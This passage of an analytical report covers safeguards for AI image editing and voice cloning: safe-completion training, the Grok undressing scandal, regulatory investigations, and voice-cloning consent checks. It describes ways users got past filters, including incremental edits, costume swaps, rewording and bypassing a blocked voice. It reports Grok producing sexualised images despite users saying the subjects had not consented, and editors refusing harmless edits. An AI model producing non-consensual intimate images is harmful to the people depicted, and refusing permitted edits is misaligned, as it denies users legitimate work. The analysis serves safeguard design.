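OpenAI later changed how it trains models to handle such requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewards a model for safe and helpful answers, instead of teaching it to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse.

One example is a question about the electrical circuit needed to ignite a firework from a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model answered in full when the question sounded like an engineering exercise but refused when a slightly different wording sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, responded to the engineering version by withholding the figures and suggesting safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment.

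The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. Then it practises, and two other models score each answer from 0 to 1. One scores safety, *s*, under OpenAI's written policy, and the other scores helpfulness, *h*. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0. The reward is the product of the two scores, so it is 0. A bare refusal might score *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a useful alternative might score *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor the refusal over the dangerous answer.

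This is mostly an output rule that the model learns in training. Under the revised policy on crime, for example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no instructions. But the request still matters. If a user says "I want to blow up this building", the model must refuse even general information that it could give to someone else.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and then compared o3 with GPT-5. In the controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On malicious prompts, safety was about the same, but the safe answers were more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and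 10 points safer on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Most of these scores come from OpenAI's own automated graders, but the company also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about crime, without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, the reviewers rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, against 87% of the older method's. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the older method's in 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the method improves written answers to risky questions.

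*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, had less encouraging results. It gave 20 models benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks. When models responded to an ambiguous request with general information on the original topic, graders judged 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 19% when models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. Rewording also had a large effect, since only 53% of the sets of paraphrases got safe answers to every version. Privacy and misuse of data was among the weakest areas.

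The method may also work less well when the request includes a picture. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that accept images and found that the GPT-5 family gave safe and helpful partial answers most often, but only 7.9% of the time on average. Those models are now old, and the drop in violating pictures in Images 2.0's thinking mode suggests that OpenAI has since made progress.

### When the wrong lies in using the data

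Better training can't fix every case, because the reward depends only on the conversation and the answer. Suppose two users paste in identical emails from their managers and ask for a thank-you note in the manager's style. One manager has agreed to this and the other hasn't. If neither user mentions whether their manager agreed, the two conversations are identical, so any given note gets the same reward in both and the model can't learn to treat them differently.

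OpenAI could add a consent requirement to the policy that the safety scorer uses. In the 2025 experiments, the "sensitive information" category made up about a tenth of the prompts and covered leaks of personal data, harmful political influence and defamation. It did not cover permission to use someone's face, voice or writing. Even with a consent requirement, the scorer would need evidence of consent from outside the conversation, since a user can type that the manager agreed whether or not it is true.

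Giving less detail doesn't help much either. An overview of explosives is less dangerous than instructions because it leaves out what a bomber would need. But if the objection is to using a stranger's face at all, no version of a birthday card that keeps the face is safe. The system could offer a card with an invented face, much as it might offer safety standards to someone asking about fireworks. That protects the stranger but disappoints a user whose friend was happy to be on the card.

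## Editing photographs of real people

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos with Grok. According to The Independent, people could use it to remove someone's clothes or put them in a bikini or a sexual pose. The New York Times (2026) reports that within a few days the resulting pictures outnumbered the sexual deepfakes in collections on other websites.

Part of the reason was that the feature made this abuse easy. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by researchers at Delft University of Technology, explains that people making such pictures previously had to find a capable tool, upload a photo of the person, generate the fake in private, and then post it somewhere else. On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photo with one line of text, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread.

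### Estimating the scale

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. CCDH counted 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, which scales up to about 3 million pictures. About 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

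The sample is large enough that the margin of error for the total is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or roughly 30,000 pictures. The figure of 23,000 for children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 such images, but that figure was an estimate, not a minimum.

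The estimates depend much more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance. The New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised pictures of women. CCDH's figure is 3 million, partly because it includes men and children. A picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, so nobody knows how many of the 3 million were non-consensual, but even a small share would mean many victims.

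South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

### X's restriction

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. Five days later it announced that the Grok account would no longer permit "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", as Kapoor reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026).

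Under this rule, Grok should refuse only if the user supplies a picture of a real person and the result would show that person in revealing clothing. Combining the two conditions avoids the worst problem with a rule based only on the input and the worst problem with one based only on the output. Grok can brighten the colleague's party photo because the result isn't revealing, and it can make a swimwear catalogue with an invented model because nobody real is in it. The underwear picture meets both conditions, so Grok should refuse to make it.

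Combining two conditions doesn't make a change rule, though. A photo of a friend in swimwear meets both conditions even if the user only wants to brighten it. To allow that edit, the rule would have to depend on whether the friend was already wearing swimwear in the original.

The wording is also ambiguous. Taken literally, "images of real people in revealing clothing" describes the photo the user starts with, so Grok would refuse to brighten the beach photo but could undress someone who was fully clothed. X surely didn't mean this. The Delft researchers describe the measure as preventing edits of real people "into revealing clothing", which is much closer to a change rule and would have been better wording for X to publish.

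X announced a second measure for *generating* pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes. Generating a picture doesn't require an upload, so the measure could also cover a politician whom the user only names. But X blocked such pictures only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal." X presumably goes by the user's location, although the person in the picture may live somewhere with stricter laws.

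Grok also still allowed some nudity of imaginary adults. That is consistent with a rule meant to protect real people, and most laws on intimate images make the same distinction. But it makes it much more important that the system correctly judges who is real. If Grok mistakes a real woman for an invented one, it could produce a nude of her, while a service that refuses all nudity would not.

### Tests and investigations

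The restriction did not stop the abuse. Engadget noted that the standalone Grok app reportedly still edited photographs to undress real people after 14 January. X's announcement had mentioned only the Grok account and Grok within X, and Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants. A company should apply a rule like this to every product that uses the same image generator, because users refused by one can open another.

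According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok made sexualised pictures of people even when users explicitly said that those people had not consented. Establishing consent is usually hard, but ignoring a user's statement that there is none is a more basic failure, because it means the system isn't checking for consent at all.

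Governments had reacted quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called X's restriction a "welcome development" but continued investigating.

Ofcom's case has moved slowly since then. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined in early February that xAI, which develops Grok, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, leaving X as the only target. It then announced that it would test Grok on X in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. In October, Ofcom decided to focus on X's duties about illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*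 (2026). It had not yet issued provisional findings and planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission announced a separate case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission is investigating whether X did this before it added Grok's features. Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) reports that X must keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of the year.

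Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." The Commission's case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, a day after the EU's ban on undressing tools began to apply. So designers can't yet learn from either investigation which safeguards would have been good enough.

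### What Grok still produced in February and March

The Delft researchers collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had introduced its restriction, so their figures cover what the restriction did not block.

Grok had made a picture in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. They used Qwen3.5, an open model that accepts text and images, to judge whether the user had asked for an intimate picture of a real person and whether Grok had complied. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations, and one researcher confirmed 1,526, which is 3.05% of the 50,041. In 1,469 of the confirmed cases, users referred to the subject of the picture in the third person. In the other 57, they presented themselves as the subject, so some of those requests may have been consensual.

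The two studies counted different things, so the difference between 65% before the restriction and 3% after it doesn't show that the restriction lowered the rate. CCDH counted every sexualised picture, while the Delft researchers counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and got one. The Delft researchers have no comparable data from before the restriction, and they say they can't determine whether the rate rose or fell.

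The true rate could be higher than 3.05%. The researcher reviewed only conversations that the model had flagged, and nobody checked the other 47,398 apart from a small validation sample. If one in 100 of those was a violation, the study missed about 470 cases. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures may also have contained more abuse than average, since X or the users could have deleted the worst pictures. The true rate could also be lower, because a single person made the final decisions and another reviewer might have rejected some of the 1,526.

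A small number of users made many of these requests. Of the 839 users involved, 170 had more than one case, and they accounted for 56.2% of all cases. The nine most active accounted for 20.3%. If X had suspended each user after a first confirmed case and nobody had come back with a new account, 687 of the 1,526 cases would not have happened. This is a good reason to act against accounts, especially since X had limited Grok's image features to paying subscribers. But the other 839 cases would still have happened, so suspensions can't replace a check on each edit.

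Removal after a complaint is an even weaker safeguard. The Delft paper describes an earlier audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), who reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

### Why annotators disagreed about the same pictures

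Before relying on the model, three of the Delft researchers independently labelled 200 conversations. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.725 for whether the user had asked for an intimate picture and 0.736 for whether Grok had complied. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, any two of them would have disagreed about 13% or 14% of the time.

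Sometimes a picture was missing or the conversation was too short to interpret. The annotators also disagreed about whether the picture showed a real person. Someone who has never seen the person before has to judge mostly by how the face looks, and phone filters can make real faces look artificial while image generators make invented faces look real.

They also had trouble deciding whether the input and the output showed the same person. An image editor may redraw a face while it changes the clothes, so the result can look like a relative of the original person. If the user supplied several photos, it may be unclear whose face the editor used. Even an inaccurate likeness could humiliate the person, because her friends might recognise her from her hair and the room behind her.

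Finally, they disagreed about whether a picture was intimate and whether an edit had made it more so. A change rule depends on the second judgment, so it keeps the subjective part of an output rule. For example, two people can agree that an edit shortened a skirt but disagree about whether it made the photo sexual.

A designer can remove some of these disagreements by changing the question. The draft rule for adults treats any realistic picture a user supplies as a picture of a real person, so nobody has to guess whether the person exists. Identity also becomes easier to judge if the check considers what the user asked for. If the user uploaded a colleague's photo and asked Grok to undress her, the system should refuse even if the result would look only a little like her. Deciding what counts as intimate remains difficult, and a company probably can't do better than giving reviewers a list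 of body parts and plenty of examples.

### Small edits and borrowed costumes

Few people would object to a rule against undressing strangers, but many users on X made less obvious requests. The Delft researchers sorted the requests into 11 overlapping types, and only 42.2% of the conversations included an outright request to remove clothes or show more of the body. The table shows several other types and how each could get past a simple check.

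| Requested change | Share of the 1,526 conversations | Why a simple check could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the clothing more revealing | 60.4% | Each edit can be small, and the person stays dressed |
| Swap in a specific costume | 28.4% | The costume may be in a second picture |
| Add effects, props or another person | 25.5% | The clothes may stay the same |
| Change the pose or camera angle | 20.2% | The clothes may stay the same |
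| Change the material or its transparency | 14.7% | The person wears the same garment |
| Replace the clothes with swimwear | 5.2% | Swimwear is acceptable in many pictures |

Three quarters of the conversations involved at least two types of change. Users may have asked for these over several messages or in a single request, such as one for a new outfit and a new pose. In either case, a system that checks each change separately will underestimate the total effect.

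If a check blocks only edits that make a picture at least 20 points more revealing on a 100-point scale, a user can still make it 60 points more revealing with four edits of 15 points each. Comparing each result with the original would catch this, but on X the original may be in someone else's post, several replies up. The Delft researchers therefore recommend checking the whole conversation before Grok publishes anything.

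A different problem arises when the costume comes from a second picture. A user typically gives Grok a photo of the target and a photo of an outfit, and asks it to dress the target in the outfit. As in the earlier example with the raincoat and the lingerie, the instruction alone doesn't reveal the problem. A filter for uploads finds a dressed person and a costume, perhaps on a hanger. A filter for the result finds an adult in a costume, which could be an ordinary advertisement if the person had agreed to wear it. Each filter can work as intended and still let the picture through, because the picture is objectionable for showing a particular woman in an outfit she never chose to wear.

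These cases also show that the draft rule could miss a sexualised pose or a revealing costume, because it covers only sexual acts and body parts that are bare or covered only by underwear. A company could add the words "or changes a real person's clothes, body or pose so that the picture becomes sexual." This wording is vaguer than a list of body parts and would probably cause some mistaken refusals, for example of pictures of dancers. It still seems worth adding, given how common requests for such edits were on X, but only for edits that change the person's clothes, body or pose, since otherwise it would also forbid improving the lighting in a dancer's own photos.

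### Refusing edits that harm nobody

Checks can also block harmless edits. In *Image Generation*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the company's image editor refused such edits because of the clothes people were already wearing. The user said it refused every request to colourise one black-and-white picture, for example, and could fail to remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photo because a woman in the photo had bare shins.

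The user concluded that OpenAI was judging the finished picture and ignoring what the edit had changed. Uploading a photo also seemed to trigger much stricter limits. The editor would draw an invented person in a bikini, but it usually rejected results based on a photo unless the people in it were almost fully covered. Asking it to add "modesty tights" often got a rejected picture accepted. If that is right, the rule encouraged people to alter a photo more than they wanted to.

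This is one person's account of a system OpenAI has since replaced. The user had tested the developer version only lightly, and another forum member replied that outsiders can't know how the moderation works. Still, the pattern fits a strict output rule that applies only to photos of people. An exception like the EU's, for edits that reveal no more of the body than the original, would allow the colourised picture without making it easier to undress someone.

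The user also reported paying 37 cents for a picture that the system started generating and then blocked. Charging for such refusals seems unfair, and it means the company bears less of the cost of its own false positives.

Protective edits can fail for a similar reason. *VisualErase* aimed to make an image generator forget a celebrity's face. The training required pairs of pictures, each made up of a photo of Taylor Swift and the same photo with an invented woman's face. As described earlier, a commercial service rejected the team's request to anonymise a photo when it checked the output. In September 2026, the team tried again and described the task as removing the identity from a face. This time the service rejected the request at the input stage, under its category for public figures.

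Explaining the purpose more clearly therefore didn't help. The input check may have reacted to the famous face, which an anonymising request has to include. The output check's reaction is harder to explain, because the result may still have looked like Swift or the check may have been wrong. A celebrity detector used elsewhere in the paper identified Swift in eight pictures in which the researchers saw no resemblance to her.

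The researchers then made the edits on their own computers with an openly available model, generating six versions of each of 50 photos. The detector didn't detect Swift in any of the 300 pictures, and every pixel outside the edited face area was identical to the original. A commercial service could use the same two tests to recognise a successful anonymisation. Someone could still misuse such a picture, for example by putting a new face on a stolen photo for a fake dating profile. But that is a problem of deception, and a filter for public figures wouldn't prevent it when the stolen photo shows an ordinary person.

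The refusal didn't protect Swift either, since the researchers switched to a tool without the service's checks. Most users who want to anonymise a photo can't set up such a tool, so they would have to leave the face as it was.

### An order for deciding

These failures suggest an order for asking the questions about realistic pictures. Consent comes late because it is the hardest thing to check.

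1. Compare the upload with known child sexual abuse material. If it matches, refuse and report it, whatever the user asked for.
2. List everyone in the planned result who comes from a supplied photo or whom the user has named. Treat all of them as real.
3. Compare the planned result with the first photo the user supplied. If the edit leaves each person's body, clothes, pose and apparent actions as they were, go to step 6.
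4. If the edit exposes someone more or makes the picture sexual, refuse. Make an exception only for an adult who has personally agreed to this picture.
5. If the edit shows someone doing something harmful to their reputation that they never did, ask whether viewers could believe it. If they could, refuse or offer a version that nobody would mistake for a record of a real event.
6. Generate the picture and compare it with the original again before showing it to the user.

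This order allows an edit that only anonymises a face, because such an edit is neither sexual nor accusatory. It also allows a stranger's face on a birthday card. A company that objects to using people's faces without permission would have to add a consent check after step 2, and would then refuse many more harmless requests.

Suppose a user wants to restore a scratched, faded family photo from a 1970s beach holiday, in which two children are wearing swimsuits. The restoration changes nothing about the people, so the request passes step 3 and doesn't need their consent, which some of them may no longer be alive to give. OpenAI's 2025 editor would have refused the request at launch because the photo shows children, and X's restriction, taken literally, would have blocked it because of the swimwear.

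Step 6 still matters for this photo because a program that adds colour has to guess the original colours, and it might give a pale swimsuit the colour of skin. If a scratch runs across the swimsuit, the program also has to invent the missing part. The final comparison should catch such a mistake, and the system can then try again instead of refusing to edit a family's holiday photo.

In a virtual clothes fitting, the user supplies a photo of a person and a picture of a garment, so the request has almost the same form as the costume swaps on X. If the garment is a winter coat, the request passes steps 4 and 5, and it hardly matters whose photo it is. A shop can simplify the check by offering only garments from its own catalogue, because staff can then decide in advance which ones are revealing.

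Lingerie needs more care. The shop could ask the customer to record their face live and check it against the photo. A match would be reasonable evidence that the photo shows the customer. Someone could defeat that check, so the shop might prefer to show the lingerie on an invented body with the customer's measurements. The customer would see the fit slightly less accurately, but nobody could use the shop to turn a stranger's photo into an intimate picture.

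Political satire usually depends on showing something that never happened, so a rule against all false pictures of politicians would forbid most of it. A picture of a minister with a three-metre wooden nose passes step 5, because nobody will believe it. A realistic picture of the same minister accepting an envelope of cash doesn't pass, even if the user says it is a joke, because others can share it without the explanation. The system could offer to draw the scene as a cartoon instead.

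Sexual satire is a harder case. One user in the Delft data asked Grok to put Donald Trump in a rabbit costume with a revealing bodysuit, and the researchers included that conversation among their 1,526 cases. Some people would call the request a legitimate joke about a powerful man. Under the order, the system would refuse a realistic version at step 4 and leave a cartoon to the company's other rules. This limits satirists, but an exception for public figures would also cover the actresses and musicians whom users on X often targeted.

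The request to undress someone in a photo fails at step 4, before the system generates anything. If the user says the person agreed, the system would need confirmation from that person, and a company with no reliable way to get it should refuse. If the user says the person did not agree, the system should refuse without further checks. In either case, the company should count the attempt against the account so it can suspend people who keep trying.

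## Cloning voices

The problem with an edited photo is often visible in the image, but a recording of a cloned voice usually sounds harmless. "Hi, it's me, can you call me back on this number?" is an innocent sentence, but a stranger can begin a fraud by playing it to a woman in her grandson's voice. The harm depends on who seems to be speaking and who is listening, and a classifier that receives only the audio usually can't establish either. A rule based on outputs therefore has less evidence to rely on for voices than for pictures, so the decision to refuse depends more on where the voice came from.

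### How a clone is made

A developer first trains a speech model on recordings of many people, so that it learns how text turns into sound and how voices differ. To clone a voice, a user supplies a short clip. The software typically converts the clip into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, much like a face embedding. The model then generates new speech from that description and whatever text the user types. If *r* is the recording and *t* is the text, the result is

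*y* = *G*(*t*, *E*(*r*))

where *E* describes the speaker and *G* generates the speech.

According to xAI's developer guide *Custom Voices*, the company accepts clips of up to 120 seconds and recommends at least 90. The clone copies the speaker's delivery as well as the sound of the voice, so xAI advises anyone who wants an audiobook narrator to record a few paragraphs of prose at the right pace. The user gets a short code for the voice and can reuse it with any text.

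An image editor usually receives the photo along with the request to edit it, but a voice service may receive the recording only once, when the user creates the voice. Later requests contain just text and a code for the voice, so the service has to apply an input rule at creation. It has to apply an output rule to every request, checking words that nobody had written when the speaker agreed.

A rule against making people say things they never said is of little use for voice clones, because every word is new and the rule would forbid cloning altogether. The rule does work for editing an existing recording. It would allow removing the hiss from a grandfather's old tape, since that changes nothing he said, but it would forbid cutting the "not" from "I did not take the money", which reverses the meaning.

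### Six products and their consent checks

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, announced in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The researchers chose free or cheap tools and tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each one, using publicly available audio.

Testers easily cloned voices with four companies' products: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Justin Brookman told a US Senate subcommittee that these companies had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). They only asked users to declare, for example by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both.

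Descript did more to check consent by requiring the user to record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami called this "somewhat effective" because the statement is hard to fake without another cloning tool, though an impersonator may well have one. Resemble AI required users to record audio live instead of uploading a file. The researchers got past that check, but IT Brew reports that the clone wasn't a "compelling" impersonation. Brookman testified that Resemble AI also required a set phrase, which the two news reports don't mention.

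A good check before cloning a voice needs evidence both that the speaker agreed, such as a consent statement, and that the speaker was present, such as a live recording. Presence alone isn't enough, because someone chatting on a video call may have no idea that anyone wants to clone their voice.

Consumer Reports used one person's voice to test a handful of products, chosen to represent a range of practices. The test can't show what share of all cloning services relied on a tick box, but it shows that an ordinary user could clone a stranger's voice with well-known products. That is enough to make a declaration look like a poor safeguard.

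### What the companies require now

Some of these companies have since changed their rules. In July 2026, law students at UCLA prepared Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which criticized Speechify. The students cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and concluded that neither the tick box nor a script for users to read aloud gave real evidence of consent. On 23 September, Speechify stopped letting developers submit a name and email address as proof of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes a new "consent challenge" that developers must use instead. However, the students had tested Speechify's consumer products, so this change may not fix everything they found.

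ElevenLabs lets customers make its highest-quality clones only of their own voices, according to a November 2026 article by the software company Fora Soft. To use someone else's voice, a customer needs that person to create and verify the clone on their own account and then share it. FreeAcademy's *Voice Cloning*, part of an online course, says ElevenLabs now verifies every clone, but a course website is weak evidence for a company's current rules.

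OpenAI, which was not in the test, has one of the stricter published rules. Only eligible customers can create a voice from a recording. They must supply a sample of up to 60 seconds and a second recording in which the same person reads a fixed statement that includes the words "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model." The service rejects any departure from the script, and any sample whose speaker doesn't match the statement. Comparing two recordings avoids most of the false matches that come from searching a long list of celebrities.

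The wording of the statement matters too. Microsoft has speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will "create and use a synthetic version of my voice", which makes the permission more specific than OpenAI's by tying it to one company. But Microsoft's statement begins "I … am aware that", and a person can be aware of something without agreeing to it. The best statement would combine the two by naming the speaker and the company and using the word "consent".

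Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends recording the consent statement directly from a microphone and including a sentence the speaker has never said. This sentence is better evidence than a standard phrase because an old recording is unlikely to contain it. Hugging Face concedes that this is "not foolproof", since synthetic speech could still imitate the speaker.

These statements, like permission to use someone's likeness in Sora, don't cover what the clone will say. A company could add the permitted uses to the statement, but it would then need an output rule to check each script against them.

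### Checking the script and the voice

Consumer Reports recommended that companies automatically block phrases common in scams, along with other harmful content such as sexual material. Such a filter could have helped block the messages in the test by the UCLA students, who got Speechify's voices to demand a fee for a suspended parcel, order an employee to buy gift cards, and beg a grandmother for bail money.

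The same words have legitimate uses, though. A bank may want a fake scam call for staff training, and a crime drama may need one for its plot. Both could use a stock voice, so a service could apply the filter strictly to clones and more loosely to stock voices. The filter would still miss a harmless-sounding line such as "call me back on this number", and there may be no script to filter. Brookman notes that scammers can now use software that repeats their speech in someone else's voice while they talk.

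Another option is to refuse voices too close to a protected one. ElevenLabs introduced a "no-go voices" policy for political candidates after someone used its tools to make robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged people from voting. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the service would still clone Biden's voice. Even a block that works perfectly protects only the people on the list, so it wouldn't stop a scammer from copying the voice of someone's grandson.

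OpenAI made the problem much easier for ChatGPT in 2024 by checking for voices it had approved instead of voices it wanted to protect. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode at the time, could generate many voices, and in rare cases during testing it unintentionally imitated the user's. OpenAI trained it to use only a few preset voices created with voice actors. A separate output classifier checked the audio as the model spoke and cut it off if the voice no longer matched the chosen preset.

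OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that this classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests. The tests included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The classifier's precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 to 5 percent of its alarms were false. That share could have been much larger in real use, where the model rarely left its preset voice. OpenAI warned that the system might disconnect too many conversations in languages other than English.

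A check like this compares the audio with the voice of one known speaker who has already agreed, and treats any mismatch as a reason to stop, so it doesn't need a list of everyone's voice. This is probably the best output rule available for a chatbot, which doesn't need to imitate anyone else. It can't work in the same form for a service whose customers want to add new voices.

GPT-Live, which succeeded that voice mode in July 2026, checks both what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation, and can interrupt a response or end the call. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says testers found the model's behaviour on cloning and impersonation acceptable even before OpenAI worked on it, but gives no new figure for how reliably the model keeps to its preset voice.

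### Voices that sound like someone else

Matching a voice to an approved preset doesn't help if the preset sounds like someone who never consented. This is the hard case for a rule based on inputs, because the result can sound like another person even when every recording is lawful.

The leading American case, *Midler v. Ford* (1988), didn't involve AI. Ford's advertising agency had a licence to use a song that Bette Midler had recorded. It hired another singer and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. A federal appeals court held that copyright doesn't cover a voice, but it let Midler sue for the imitation. An input rule would have allowed the imitation, since the agency had licensed the song and the singer had agreed to sing it. The ruling is fairly narrow. It concerns the deliberate imitation of a widely known professional singer to sell a product, so it wouldn't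 help most people whose voices are copied.

A similar dispute arose in May 2024 over Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices. The actress Scarlett Johansson said she had declined a request from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to voice ChatGPT. She found Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice. OpenAI said the voice was that of another professional actress speaking naturally, and stopped offering it.

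If OpenAI's account is right, a rule against resembling Johansson would also harm the other actress, who agreed to the work and would lose it because somebody more famous sounds like her. OpenAI's offer to Johansson may suggest that it wanted a voice like hers, but the company said it had cast the other actress before it contacted Johansson. A company can't easily measure its intentions with a classifier, but it can keep a record of what it asked its voice actors to do. An instruction to sound like a particular person should be enough to reject the voice.

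David Greene's suit against Google raises the same problem, but the parties agree on fewer facts. Greene hosted *Morning Edition* on the American radio network NPR for almost a decade. He says the male host in Google's NotebookLM, which turns uploaded documents into podcasts, copies his voice. In *Complaint*, Greene (2026) alleges that Google trained on his recordings, but also that it imitated him "regardless of the precise technical means used." Google told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the claims are "baseless" and that the voice is based on a paid professional actor.

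Greene's evidence includes a comparison by a voice-forensics company, which reported 53% to 60% confidence that Google had used his voice in training. The company's scale runs from −100% to 100%, and it treats scores above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples have the same speaker. Other NPR hosts showed little or no similarity to Google's voice, which counts against the idea that Google's voice simply sounds like public radio.

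But a similarity score is better evidence about the output than about the input. If Google's actor happens to sound like Greene, the software could produce the same score even if Google never used Greene's recordings. The company that ran the test also chose Greene because listeners had already noticed a resemblance, so a fairly high score is less surprising than it would be for a randomly chosen host. It would be more useful to run the same test on a few hundred male voice actors and report how many score above 53%.

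Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied recordings, which would make it a copyright matter. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed on 23 July in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He found that Greene's claims were "fundamentally about the program's outputs" and sent the case back to California state court. He compared the case to *Midler*, with AI in place of the hired singer. He did not decide whether Google had imitated Greene or rule on Google's request to dismiss the case.

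Breyer contrasted these cases with one in which Sony had used a sample of a singer's own recording. The singer's complaint rested entirely on that recording, so copyright law governed it. American law therefore already roughly distinguishes input from output. Copyright concerns what a company copied, while the *right of publicity*, which limits commercial use of a person's identity, can apply to a voice that merely sounds like theirs.

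A company can test for resemblance before it launches a voice. It could play the voice to 200 people who hear a lot of radio and watch a lot of films, and ask whether it reminds them of anyone. If 60 of them independently name the same presenter, the company should probably choose another voice, even if its paperwork is in order. If three do, it can reasonably go ahead. The test wouldn't protect people who aren't famous, but strangers are also much less likely to recognise their voices.

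The test matters more as companies start to create voices without recordings. OpenAI now lets customers describe a voice by traits such as pitch, accent and pace, and generates one to match. It requires no consent statement, because there is no speaker to consent. OpenAI tells customers not to ask it to imitate a named person, but a detailed description could still produce a voice that listeners recognise.

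### When the recordings were the actors' own

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is a simpler case for an input rule. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), people who turned out to be Lovo employees hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelancing site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. The law firm Offit Kurman explains that the actors believed the recordings were for limited research. They later discovered their voices in YouTube videos and podcasts, and they accuse Lovo of selling clones of their voices.

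The actors say Lovo used their own recordings, so nobody has to judge a resemblance. Even a fairly careful consent check might have passed, since both actors made the recordings willingly and were paid, but the problem was the purpose. In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken let their claims for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity proceed, but dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the actors' messages with Lovo's staff supported the allegation that the company had gone beyond what they agreed to.

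The actors may not get much even if they win. Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026 because of Lovo's bankruptcy, and Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the company's estimated assets at $245,224. A service that buys recordings from actors should therefore ask for a statement that mentions cloning and the intended uses, and keep it with the voice so that any company that takes over the recordings can see what the actors agreed to.

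### Four requests

The table applies the checks to four requests that a cloning service might receive.

| Request | Spoken consent check | Output checks | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient wants to preserve a failing voice | Passes if the patient can still read the statement | A scam filter may block ordinary speech | Allow, with another way to prove consent |
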